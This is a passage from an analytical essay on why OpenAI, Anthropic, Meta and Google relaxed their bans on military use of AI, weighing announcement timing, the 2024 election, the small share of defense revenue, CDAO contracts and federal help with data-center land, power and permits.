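The well-known cluster at the end of 2024 was mostly partnerships. The four rule changes were further apart, with gaps of about five, five and three months. That is slow for companies rushing to match each other. The timing fits companies that revised their policies after seeing that a rival could bear the criticism, but it would also fit companies that decided independently.

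Very short gaps between announcements are poor evidence that one lab copied another. Anthropic cannot have arranged its deal with Palantir in response to Meta's announcement three days earlier. According to Anthropic's release, Claude had become available on Palantir's platform "earlier this month", so the engineering and much of the legal work must have preceded Meta's post. OpenAI announced its partnership with Anduril 27 days after Anthropic's announcement. A loose partnership could be arranged in that time, but it would be quick for one involving military data. Fortune (2024) had already reported on 17 October that OpenAI appeared to be moving into defense contracting.

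The labs' new rules differed more in wording than we would expect if they had copied each other's policies. OpenAI deleted a phrase, replacing a specific ban with a general one against harm, and a company that wanted to imitate it could have done the same. Anthropic instead wrote a clause permitting private exceptions. Meta made an exception to its ban for national security work, and Google replaced its list of forbidden uses with a policy of weighing each case.

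The labs' justifications converged more than their rules did. In January 2024 OpenAI cited readability and cybersecurity. That November Meta's Nick Clegg wrote of "the global race for AI leadership", and the next month OpenAI and Anduril put "US AI Leadership" in the title of their release. Google cited a "global competition" for AI leadership in February 2025, and in July Anthropic wrote that democracies should maintain "technological leadership". The companies may have borrowed this language from one another, or they may have been writing for the same officials in Washington, who already talked about AI in these terms.

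The announcements reveal little about whether one lab took another's decisions into account. Clegg's post names partners but no competing lab's change of policy, and neither Anthropic's post of June 2024 nor Google's of February 2025 mentions one. This omission is weak evidence, because companies seldom credit rivals for their decisions. Google came closest when it observed that "numerous organizations and governments" were developing AI for fields including national security. Journalists drew connections more freely. McKay's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* describes Anthropic's and Meta's deals as part of a trend in which AI companies sought both revenue and a larger role in national security, but this does not establish that one deal caused the other.

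Google is the lab most likely to have followed its competitors. It changed its weapons rule 13 months after OpenAI dropped its military ban, and after Anthropic and Meta had also changed their rules to allow defense customers. Of the large American labs that changed course, Google by then had the most restrictive written commitment on weapons, and keeping it might have meant losing work that its competitors could accept. But Google removed the commitment 15 days after Trump's inauguration, so the timing supports a political explanation equally well.

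OpenAI was the first of the four labs to change its rule, so it was not following the others, but it might have been imitating companies that already sold to the armed forces. Its largest investor, Microsoft, had been offering OpenAI's models to the Defense Department since 2023 under Microsoft's own policy, and the January change let OpenAI do some of this directly.

Another explanation for the cluster is that the labs were dealing with the same contractors. Palantir and Amazon were both on Meta's list of 4 November and in Anthropic's deal of 7 November, and Anduril was on Meta's list and in OpenAI's announcement a month later. By October Palantir was also offering GPT-4 to agencies jointly with Microsoft. Contractors that sell AI platforms have good reason to offer several companies' models, because customers want a choice and the contractors don't want to depend on a single supplier. If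 Palantir and Anduril were approaching every leading lab that autumn, the labs would have signed at about the same time even if none had been watching the others.

The cluster could even be a coincidence. Six of the moves in the table fell in the 13 months to February 2025. Six dates picked at random from a period that long would include three within 30 days of each other about a quarter of the time.

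### Before and after the vote

OpenAI changed its policy more than a year before Trump took office, and Anthropic added its clause when Joe Biden was still the Democratic candidate, so the election result cannot have caused either change. Meta published its exception before anyone knew who would win. Anthropic and Palantir announced their arrangement after the result, but they must have negotiated the terms earlier.

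It is conceivable that Meta made its exception because executives expected Trump to win, though the exception would also have been useful under a Harris administration that worried about China. That explanation is far-fetched for OpenAI, which changed its policy in January 2024 so quietly that the change could hardly have won favor with anyone.

The election might explain OpenAI's deal with Anduril and Google's new principles, since both came late enough for executives to have considered the result. But OpenAI had already begun moving toward defense work under Biden, so Google is the only lab that first loosened a published restriction after the vote. The result may have made Google's decision easier or brought it forward. The CDAO agreements also came under Trump, but the CDAO had set up a unit to speed the military's adoption of advanced AI in 2024, before he returned to the presidency.

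OpenAI's dates also fit poorly with the simplest revenue explanation, that labs relax their rules just before bidding for a contract. Seventeen months passed between its new policy and its CDAO award. There was also no obvious rush of Defense Department orders in January 2024, when the policy changed. Two months earlier, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had said that most available AI was not "technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles. The dates don't rule out that OpenAI was preparing for a market it expected to grow, or for sales through other companies. Google fits the simple explanation better, with five months between its new principles and its agreement.

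Securitization theory also predicts that talk of national survival comes before the new rules. But OpenAI quietly changed its policy first and adopted the language of American leadership later. In its June 2024 post, Anthropic wrote about peace, security and public service but not about a race with another country. Meta and Google did use the language of competition when they changed their rules, so the theory may help explain why the later labs found the step easier.

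OpenAI and Anthropic, the two start-ups, changed their rules before Meta and Google, which had large profits from advertising. This order fits several explanations. It would be expected if the labs most in need of money moved first, or if labs expecting very powerful AI soon sought out governments early. It also fits Srnicek's account, since start-ups depend less than Google does on customers around the world. But the order is only weak support for any of these explanations, because two particular companies out of four would come first by chance one time in six.

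### Decisions and announcements

All these comparisons use public dates, but the labs often acted before announcing it. OpenAI was working with DARPA before it changed its policy. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025) reports that agencies were already using Claude Gov, a set of models built for those customers, when Anthropic introduced it on 5 June 2025. The head of Anthropic's public sector business said in July 2025 that the company's earliest federal deployments were in national security and had begun more than a year before. That means they began no later than mid-July 2024, and possibly before the post of 26 June.

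The delay between deciding on a change and publishing it probably varied between labs, so the order of the announcements may not match the order of the decisions. A start-up can rewrite a policy in weeks, whereas Google had to revise principles that it had cited for seven years in dealings with staff, customers and governments. Google may have decided to drop its weapons pledge well before the election and published the decision afterwards. Meta may have agreed terms with its contractors before or after Anthropic did. An event cannot have caused a change that was already public, so the date of OpenAI's move is strong evidence against the election as the original cause. The public dates are much less reliable for working out which lab influenced which.

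Because this account covers only five companies, one of which had no rule to change, a single new document could change it. The most useful would be emails or board papers from late 2023, when OpenAI must have been drafting its new policy. The heavily redacted papers that The Intercept obtained cover the July 2025 agreements and later amendments, which came after all four labs had changed their rules.

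## What defense work was worth to the labs

The Defense Department can be a minor customer for a software company despite its budget. Lauren Dailey, who worked on technology purchases for the department's Silicon Valley office, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" to companies there, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It was also a minor customer for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose direct military income, actual or expected, was about 1 or 2 percent of revenue by most available figures. That income alone is too small to explain why either company changed its rules, though both may have hoped for larger contracts later, or for private customers who would trust a military supplier.

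### The four CDAO agreements

Each agreement CDAO made in the summer of 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*, the work was to last two years, so a lab could earn at most an average of $100 million a year. It may have earned much less. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives the ceilings but not the amounts paid.

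The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives the main figures, including revenue of $13.07 billion. The full $200 million is 1.5 percent of that revenue, or 0.8 percent a year if spread over two years.

The share is larger for Anthropic, which had revenue of $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm that draws on the company's stock market filings. An average of $100 million a year would be 2.2 percent of that revenue. The same sum is well under a tenth of 1 percent of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Google's parent company takes in each year. The money probably mattered most to xAI, the youngest of the four, which announced its award together with a set of products for government buyers. But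 xAI had no ban on military use to drop, so its need for money can't explain why the other labs changed their policies.

The contract papers released to The Intercept show that the labs got more than money. Under all four agreements, the department could give a company test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its own plans for adopting AI. The company would comment on those plans and brief officials on what its current models could do and what it expected of the next ones. Google's agreement called for the company to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI". A supplier that knows what its customer intends to buy, and helps shape the plan, has an advantage when larger orders come, and an executive interested only in revenue might have valued that advantage more than the first $200 million.

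The work also grew, with later versions of the contracts listing additional products and services, but the government blacked out the descriptions. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI made follow-up agreements to run their models on classified networks. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February lets it send engineers to work with military staff, including at the commands that run combat operations. Those engineers are expensive, so the revenue figures overstate how much a lab gained financially.

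One version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", or one that would seldom refuse a military request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI called this an early draft and said it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. If OpenAI's account is right, the company refused a term its customer wanted and still kept the contract, so the episode doesn't show how much it would have conceded for the money.

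### What Anthropic told a court

The most detailed public figures for a lab's defense business come from a lawsuit. In March 2026, after a dispute with the Defense Department over limits on military use, Anthropic sued to stop the department from designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a company's products from defense contracts. Three executives described the likely damage in court declarations, which Reuters summarized in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

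Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, expected the company to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts. Ramasamy had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the whole public sector in 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) at $14 billion. The expected defense loss equals about 1.1 percent of that, and the expected public-sector revenue about 3.6 percent.

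Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said that "hundreds of millions" of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone might be at risk. That means at least $200 million, or 1.4 percent of the run rate, but the amount could be several times higher. Rao may have counted sales that Ramasamy's figure left out, such as those through contractors.

Anthropic had good reason to estimate these figures high, because it was asking a judge to act quickly and claiming serious harm improved its chances. The figures also included contracts it had not yet won. They are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, which strengthens the case that direct defense revenue was small.

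| Sum | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO ceiling, $200 million | OpenAI's 2025 revenue, $13.07 billion | 1.5% |
| Average yearly ceiling, $100 million | OpenAI's 2025 revenue, $13.07 billion | 0.8% |
| Average yearly ceiling, $100 million | Anthropic's 2025 revenue, $4.585 billion | 2.2% |
| Expected Defense Department revenue, $150 million | Anthropic's run rate in February 2026, $14 billion | 1.1% |
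| Expected public-sector revenue, $500 million | Anthropic's run rate in February 2026, $14 billion | 3.6% |

The last two shares would have fallen during the year even without the dispute. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Sacra, and $500 million is 1.5 percent of that.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus seems to give an even lower share. Reuters saw a version of the document at the start of October 2026, before Anthropic filed it publicly on the 26th. A photo caption in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) puts government agency contracts at less than 1 percent of annual revenue. A caption is weak evidence, and Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), another version of the Reuters story, doesn't include the figure.

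If the caption is accurate and refers to 2025, Anthropic earned less than $46 million that year from contracts with all government agencies. That is plausible, because the CDAO agreement was less than six months old at the end of the year. The figure may also exclude agencies that used Claude through Palantir or Amazon, because those companies hold the contracts. If the figure refers to 2026, it is a poor guide to what Anthropic had hoped to earn, because President Trump ordered federal agencies that February to stop using the company's models.

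According to the filings, as reported by Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the caption is right, that is several times what the company earned from governments.

Palantir, by contrast, earns about half its revenue from governments. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, puts the company's defense revenue at $903 million in fiscal 2025. The Bulletin credits a surge in military work with making Palantir profitable. Palantir could hardly give up its Defense Department work, whereas Anthropic could lose every government customer it expected to have in 2026 and keep more than 95 percent of its revenue, provided its private customers stayed.

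### Losses, computing bills and $1 subscriptions

OpenAI was losing a great deal of money when it took on defense work, but the contracts were too small to cover much of its costs. It spent $34 billion in 2025, or about $93 million a day, so the full $200 million would have paid for little more than two days. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power. OpenAI's operating loss that year was $20.92 billion, and its net loss, which includes financial items outside the running of the business, was $60.4 billion.

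Anthropic's position was similar. In the first nine months of 2025, it had revenue of $2.5 billion and spent $4.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. One year's share of the CDAO ceiling would have covered about six days of that spending. Both companies were relying on investors to pay the difference. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus.

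A company with losses like these would normally look for the revenue that is easiest to earn, even if it wanted every extra dollar. Defense sales are slow and need special security arrangements, and at Google they had already provoked a staff revolt. Selling to programmers was much more lucrative. Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025, and by February 2026 the tool had run-rate revenue of more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the average yearly ceiling of the CDAO agreement.

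In August 2025, within weeks of the last CDAO awards, OpenAI and Anthropic also each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. These offers covered civilian agencies, so they are only indirect evidence about defense. They are very hard to explain as an attempt to raise revenue that year, since a dollar could not cover the cost of the computing power each new user required.

A business might still make such an offer to earn more later. Software companies often charge little at first, because staff who have built a tool into their work are reluctant to give it up when the price rises. If this was the plan, the labs were treating the federal government as a market worth paying to enter. But a lab that mainly wanted goodwill from the Trump administration would have made the same offer. Renewal prices would help distinguish the two motives, because a lab that wanted revenue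 would eventually have to charge more.

### How much the military spends on AI

Whether the Defense Department was worth courting at a loss depends on how much it might eventually spend on AI. Nobody has a reliable total because, as Toh and Ayoub explain, AI is a component of many different systems and the department's intelligence agencies can keep their purchases secret.

The closest thing to an official figure for the Defense Department's AI spending is the $13.4 billion it requested for "autonomy and autonomous systems" in 2026. That figure includes the cost of whole drones and weapons, not just their AI, but leaves out software that predicts repairs, organizes supplies or handles office work. The four CDAO agreements could together cost an average of $400 million a year, about 3 percent of the request.

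Toh and Ayoub also estimate that AI-related programs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. The figure comes from spending forecasts made over several years rather than a yearly budget, and the programs include contracts that may never reach their ceilings. One of them is a 2018 Army contract with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for headsets that overlay information on a soldier's view. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army has since transferred the contract to Anduril. Another is the Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

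Little of this money goes to general-purpose models like those the labs sell. The department plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing battlefield data and choosing targets. That is more than the combined ceilings of the four CDAO agreements. Some of it could reach a lab if Palantir pays to run the lab's model inside its software, but Palantir would decide how much to spend and could switch suppliers.

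The Bulletin's narrower measure covers nine AI companies that had recently won awards from CDAO or owned a large stake in a company that had. The Defense Department set aside more than $5.8 billion for work with them in the last fiscal year. This figure is probably a better guide than a sum of contract ceilings, because it counts money the department had actually allotted. But the group includes companies other than the labs, and some of its members sell the department many things besides AI. Even so, the total is less than half of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

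Google's older cloud contract may have been worth more to it than the newer agreement. Toh and Ayoub report that the department has awarded $1 billion under the contract, which Google shares with three other companies. The actual division isn't public, but an equal share would be $250 million since the end of 2022, a trivial sum for Google over three years.

### The prospect of larger contracts

The labs may still have taken small contracts in the hope of larger ones. The CDAO agreements fit that explanation well because they were for prototypes, which can lead directly to production contracts.

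Ramasamy told the court that the annual rate of Anthropic's public-sector revenue had risen fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026. The company had forecast internally that this business would reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. Even $2 billion would be 14 percent of Anthropic's total run rate at the time.

The forecast is weaker evidence than it first appears. Ramasamy gave it in the same declaration as the other estimates, with the same reason to make the loss look large. A fourfold rise in one month is also a poor basis for a five-year projection, because a single big order can produce it when sales are low. The rest of Anthropic was growing too. Sacra estimates that the company's run-rate revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026, and $2 billion is 2.5 percent of that. Government work would have to grow faster than the rest of the business to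 become a large part of the company.

More importantly, the forecast dates from 2026, after Anthropic added the government clause to its policy in June 2024. Executives may have had similar hopes then, but no forecast from that year is public. The same is true of OpenAI, which changed its policy in January 2024.

Palantir's history gives a rough idea of what an ambitious executive could have hoped for. Its yearly defense revenue grew from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025. Anduril's grew faster, from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025. Matching Palantir's 2025 defense revenue would have added about 7 percent to OpenAI's total revenue. That would be a useful business, but to get it OpenAI would have had to equal one of the most successful new defense suppliers of the past 20 years. To do much better, it would have had to take work from the old weapons makers. Lockheed Martin,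 the largest, had $76 billion in contract revenue in fiscal 2025.

Most prototypes do not lead quickly to large orders either. The Bulletin reports that production awards under other transaction agreements rose from $1.2 billion in fiscal 2021 to $2.2 billion in 2024. Production still made up only about 12 percent of the agreements' total value in 2024, which was more than $18 billion.

The argument that Anthropic pursued defense work for future revenue is much stronger for 2024 than for 2026, because the company was much smaller then. Anthropic says its run-rate revenue grew more than tenfold in each of the three years to February 2026, when it reached $14 billion. That puts it below $1.4 billion in February 2025 and below $140 million in February 2024. A defense contract worth $100 million a year, which nobody was offering Anthropic in 2024, would have equaled most of its run-rate revenue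 at the start of that year. Executives who didn't foresee how fast commercial sales would grow could well have expected government work to become one of the company's main businesses. The small size of defense contracts relative to Anthropic's revenue in 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a revenue motive for its first step into defense, though it makes it unlikely that revenue alone kept the company there once commercial sales had taken off.

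This reasoning applies less to OpenAI, which already had a mass market for ChatGPT in January 2024, and hardly at all to Google or Meta. Google has been one of the world's most profitable companies for years, and Meta gives Llama away.

### Contractors, businesses and investors

Defense work might also have helped labs sell to customers outside the government, most obviously defense contractors. The two largest, Lockheed Martin and RTX, had a combined $111 billion in contract revenue in fiscal 2025. If they spent 0.1 percent of that on AI models, it would come to $111 million a year, slightly more than the yearly average of a CDAO ceiling. A lab that forbade military use could have sold models to these companies for accounting, but not easily for engineering.

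Anthropic's declarations suggest that these customers mattered. Rao said the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other businesses that depended on the Defense Department. Ramasamy said that if contractors cut ties, the $500 million expected from the public sector could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether". Much of Anthropic's government business evidently went through other companies.

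The estimates for private customers were larger. Rao thought that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least four times the expected income from the whole public sector. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, gave examples. One partner had switched to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, ending Anthropic's hopes of more than $100 million in revenue. Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million had run into trouble, another customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. These cases add up to about $300 million, twice what Ramasamy expected Anthropic to lose on Defense Department contracts, though some of the deals may have survived.

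In the prospectus, Anthropic repeated the warning to investors, saying that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also listed the risk that customers could delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies write prospectuses cautiously because investors can sue them for failing to mention a risk.

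This shows that a quarrel with the Defense Department can frighten private customers, but not that working for the department attracts them. A bank may avoid a supplier that the government has called a security risk, yet have no preference between a supplier with a defense contract and one that never sought one. Anthropic would probably not have faced the designation if it had stayed out of military work. The declarations therefore help explain why a lab would find it hard to stop supplying the department, but they are weak evidence about why it started.

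Anthropic's later results also suggest that the executives overestimated the damage, or at least that other growth hid it. By Sacra's estimate, Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than quintupled between February and the end of October. The designation was narrower than many customers feared. Anthropic argued that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Defense Department contracts, so contractors could keep using the model for everything else.

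The possible effect on investors is harder to dismiss, because even a small rise in a lab's valuation can be worth billions of dollars. In February 2026 investors put $30 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $380 billion. If a reputation as a trusted government supplier had raised that valuation by 1 percent, shareholders would have gained $3.8 billion, or 19 times the ceiling of the CDAO agreement. Rao told the court that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. Some of the investors also had an interest in security. Founders Fund, which co-led the round, was an early backer of Anduril, and JPMorganChase invested partly through its Security and Resiliency Initiative.

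But when Anthropic announced the funding, it credited its growth to businesses and software developers and described work in coding, finance, law and healthcare. It did not mention the military or the government. A lab that took up defense work to impress investors would probably tell them about it, though Anthropic was already in dispute with the Defense Department by then and may have preferred to avoid the subject. A funding announcement from 2024 or early 2025 would be a fairer test.

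## Government help with power, land and permits

The federal government can give AI companies help worth far more than a $200 million contract. It owns land that suits data centers, carries out environmental reviews and lends money for power plants. A lab short of electricity might therefore take on military work to win favor with officials, even if the work paid little.

### The shortage of power

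Developers train the largest models mostly in single data centers, where they can link the chips closely, so one site needs a great deal of electricity. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) projected that a single training run would use a 2-gigawatt data center in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Anthropic expected the American AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 for training and everyday use combined.

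A large data center takes up to two years to build, by Anthropic's estimate, but the approvals can take longer. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), from the last week of the Biden administration, found that the typical project connected to the grid in 2023 had waited five years. A full environmental impact statement, which federal law requires for some projects, took about four years on average, as did a new transmission line if the site needed one. Companies can seek some approvals at the same time, but one slow approval can hold up the whole project.

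The federal government controls only part of this process. Federal law doesn't generally regulate data centers as such, and Anthropic listed state and local zoning among the most common reasons that energy projects fail. Companies can avoid zoning by building on federal land, where state and local land-use permits don't apply. They have to go through federal environmental review instead, but the government can speed that up.

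### What OpenAI and Anthropic requested

OpenAI (2024) published an infrastructure blueprint on 13 November 2024, eight days after the presidential election. The company proposed "AI Economic Zones", in which states would have incentives to approve projects faster, and a national program of transmission lines as ambitious as the interstate highways. It also proposed that civilian builders of small reactors draw on the Navy's experience with nuclear submarines. Under the heading "government backstops", it suggested that the government encourage private investment in energy projects by promising to buy their power or otherwise reducing lenders' risk. OpenAI (2025) repeated the idea of economic zones to the Department of Energy in May 2025.

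Anthropic also began with general requests. In early 2025, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* urged the White House to set a target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027 and to speed up permits. Anthropic's July report was more specific, calling for the Defense Department and the Department of Energy to lease land for data centers and for agencies to write national security exemptions that would shorten environmental reviews for large training sites. The exemptions would depend on AI's importance to the country, so a lab could benefit without a military contract. Later that month, in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the Trump administration's promise of faster permits and warned that a shortage of power could force American developers to move abroad.

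OpenAI made its most expensive request in a letter to the White House on 27 October 2025. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked the administration to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for semiconductor factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment (Lehane, 2025). The credit is worth 35 percent of the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). OpenAI's data center program, Stargate, was to cost $500 billion. If a tenth of that had qualified, the credit would have been worth $17.5 billion to OpenAI and its partners, almost 90 times the ceiling of OpenAI's agreement with CDAO.

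The letter also contains the clearest public link between OpenAI's infrastructure and its defense business. Lehane proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would together set up secure data centers for defense and intelligence work. He also asked for faster security reviews of software at the Defense Department. By late 2025, then, OpenAI was asking for help with its own data centers and offering to build some for the government. But the letter came 21 months after OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, so it is much better evidence about why the company expanded its defense work than about why it began.

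### Permission and subsidy

The government mostly helped the labs by letting them build faster. On 14 January 2025, President Biden signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It directed the Defense Department and the Department of Energy each to look for at least three sites where companies could build frontier data centers, with the aim of having them fully running by the end of 2027. The companies would receive very little money, and would pay market rent and the costs of environmental reviews and any new transmission lines and clean power.

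OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House the same month, after Donald Trump took office. The president's support gave the project publicity and suggested that permits would come easily. But in his letter, Lehane described the $500 billion as OpenAI's own commitment. He wrote that by October six sites were under way in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin, with almost 7 gigawatts of planned capacity. He did not say that any were on federal land.

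On 23 July, Trump replaced Biden's order with one that went further on both permits and money. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* offered help to data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand and to projects whose sponsors commit at least $500 million. It told agencies to exempt more of these projects from full environmental review. It awarded no money itself, but it directed the Commerce Department to set up financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

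The government did lend a large sum, but to utilities. In February 2026 the Department of Energy completed a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, according to the department's *Powering America's AI Future*. AI companies can benefit from the new power plants, but so can every other customer on the same grid.

The federal sites have gone to property investors, energy companies and contractors. In July 2025, the Department of Energy chose four sites for development from a list of 16 it had drawn up in April. A year later it picked the investment firm Brookfield to build a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus at Paducah, a former uranium plant in Kentucky. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes the project as a private investment of more than $100 billion, to be finished in 2031. At Savannah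 River in South Carolina, the engineering contractor Amentum won only the right to negotiate a lease, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026).

The largest project is at another former uranium plant, Portsmouth in Ohio. SB Energy, part of SoftBank, OpenAI's partner in Stargate, plans to build 10 gigawatts of generation there to power 10 gigawatts of data centers. The Department of Energy is leasing it the land, and SB Energy has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines. But Trump obtained $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for the power plants through a trade and investment agreement, according to *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*.

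A lab could still rent space at any of these places, so labs may benefit even though none is on the list of developers. Timing is the bigger problem, because Anthropic expected power shortages to start limiting American AI by 2028, three years before Brookfield is due to finish at Paducah. Meanwhile, OpenAI had found sites for most of Stargate without waiting for federal land.

Some attempts to offer federal land for data centers also failed. The Air Force offered parcels at five bases but received no bids for those at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. The Department of Energy invited proposals for Oak Ridge, also in Tennessee, but then declined to pursue them, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

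### The argument over a backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal backstop for its debts could help the company finance its data centers. She then said that OpenAI was not seeking one, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, also denied wanting government guarantees for the data centers. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one leading lab failed, others would take its place.

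The dispute drew new attention to Lehane's letter, as Samaa TV's *OpenAI wants a bigger slice of CHIPS Act* noted. On 18 November Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. She described the tax request as an attempt to use a credit meant for chip manufacturing to subsidize OpenAI's data centers.

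OpenAI's denial was narrower than it sounded. Altman could truthfully say the company had not asked for guarantees on its own data centers, because the backstops in its 2024 blueprint were for energy projects and the loan guarantees in Lehane's letter were for manufacturers. But cheaper power and transformers would have lowered OpenAI's costs too, and the tax credit would have applied directly to data centers.

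OpenAI had held its agreement with CDAO for almost five months when Sacks ruled out a bailout, which counts against the idea that defense work gave labs financial protection. Sacks also spoke of the leading labs as interchangeable, which an official would not do if the military could not do without one of them. But a public refusal is easy to make, and officials may have been more accommodating in private.

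### Whether the help came with military conditions

Biden's order would have required companies running data centers on federal sites to help the government use AI for "national security, military preparedness, and intelligence operations". Where procurement law allowed, they would also have had to let the government use the models they developed there for national security, at market rates or better. A lab with a complete ban on military use could hardly have signed such a lease. But Trump revoked the order before the Department of Energy had invited developers to bid for its sites, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all changed their rules before Biden signed it.

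*Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar exchange. The government would help finance power plants and speed up permits for the leading labs. In return, the labs would have to invest in security and protect important technology from foreign adversaries. A lab could have met these conditions without selling anything to the armed forces.

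Trump's order does not require defense work. A project can qualify by protecting national security, but it can also qualify on size or spending alone. The tax credit that OpenAI wanted would not have required defense work either, and the Bloomberg Government opinion article *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* complained that such credits would have "no enforceable strings attached".

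The conditions are stricter on military land, but they apply to the developer. In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle to build at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne to build at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). An Army spokesperson told Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* that the leases would last 50 years and the Army would take payment in kind. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this payment would be a share of each data center's computing power, which would be used partly for AI-driven weapons systems. A lab renting the rest of the data center would not necessarily have to supply the Army with a model.

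The Air Force asked for less, seeking data centers for commercial rather than military use, according to *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* (Mesch, 2025). Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers* states that where a developer builds a dedicated power source at a base, the Air Force requires first refusal on the electricity during a grid outage.

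So companies could get federal land, loans and faster reviews without supplying military AI. This is evidence against a formal bargain, but it can't show whether a frontier lab that refused defense work would have fared worse. All five labs were already supplying the defense or intelligence agencies by the time Trump signed his order, so there is no frontier lab without such work to compare them with.

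An informal bargain is harder to rule out, because Trump's order gives officials wide discretion. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can each declare that a project qualifies, and agencies consult industry before deciding which companies may use federal land. A lab with requests before these officials has good reason not to offend them, even if nobody mentions military contracts. Anthropic published its request for federal land the same month it signed with CDAO. The two may have been unconnected, but its executives must have known that the Defense Department might lease the company land as well as buy from it.

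This motive could have affected what the labs did in 2025, but it explains the first changes poorly. OpenAI dropped its ban eight months before the White House brought large data center companies together in September 2024, and a year before Biden's order. Anthropic added its government clause in June 2024, also before the meeting. Only Google changed its rules after Biden's order, three weeks later, and it had been seeking defense contracts for years.

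OpenAI might have foreseen the power shortage and acted early, though public forecasts at the time made the problem look much smaller. A leading forecast from 2023, cited in Anthropic's report, was that AI data centers would need 14 to 19 gigawatts worldwide by 2028. In March 2024, two months after OpenAI changed its policy, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 80 gigawatts, 56 of them in the United States. The public forecasts weaken this explanation but don't rule it out, because OpenAI knew its own plans and may have expected the higher number.

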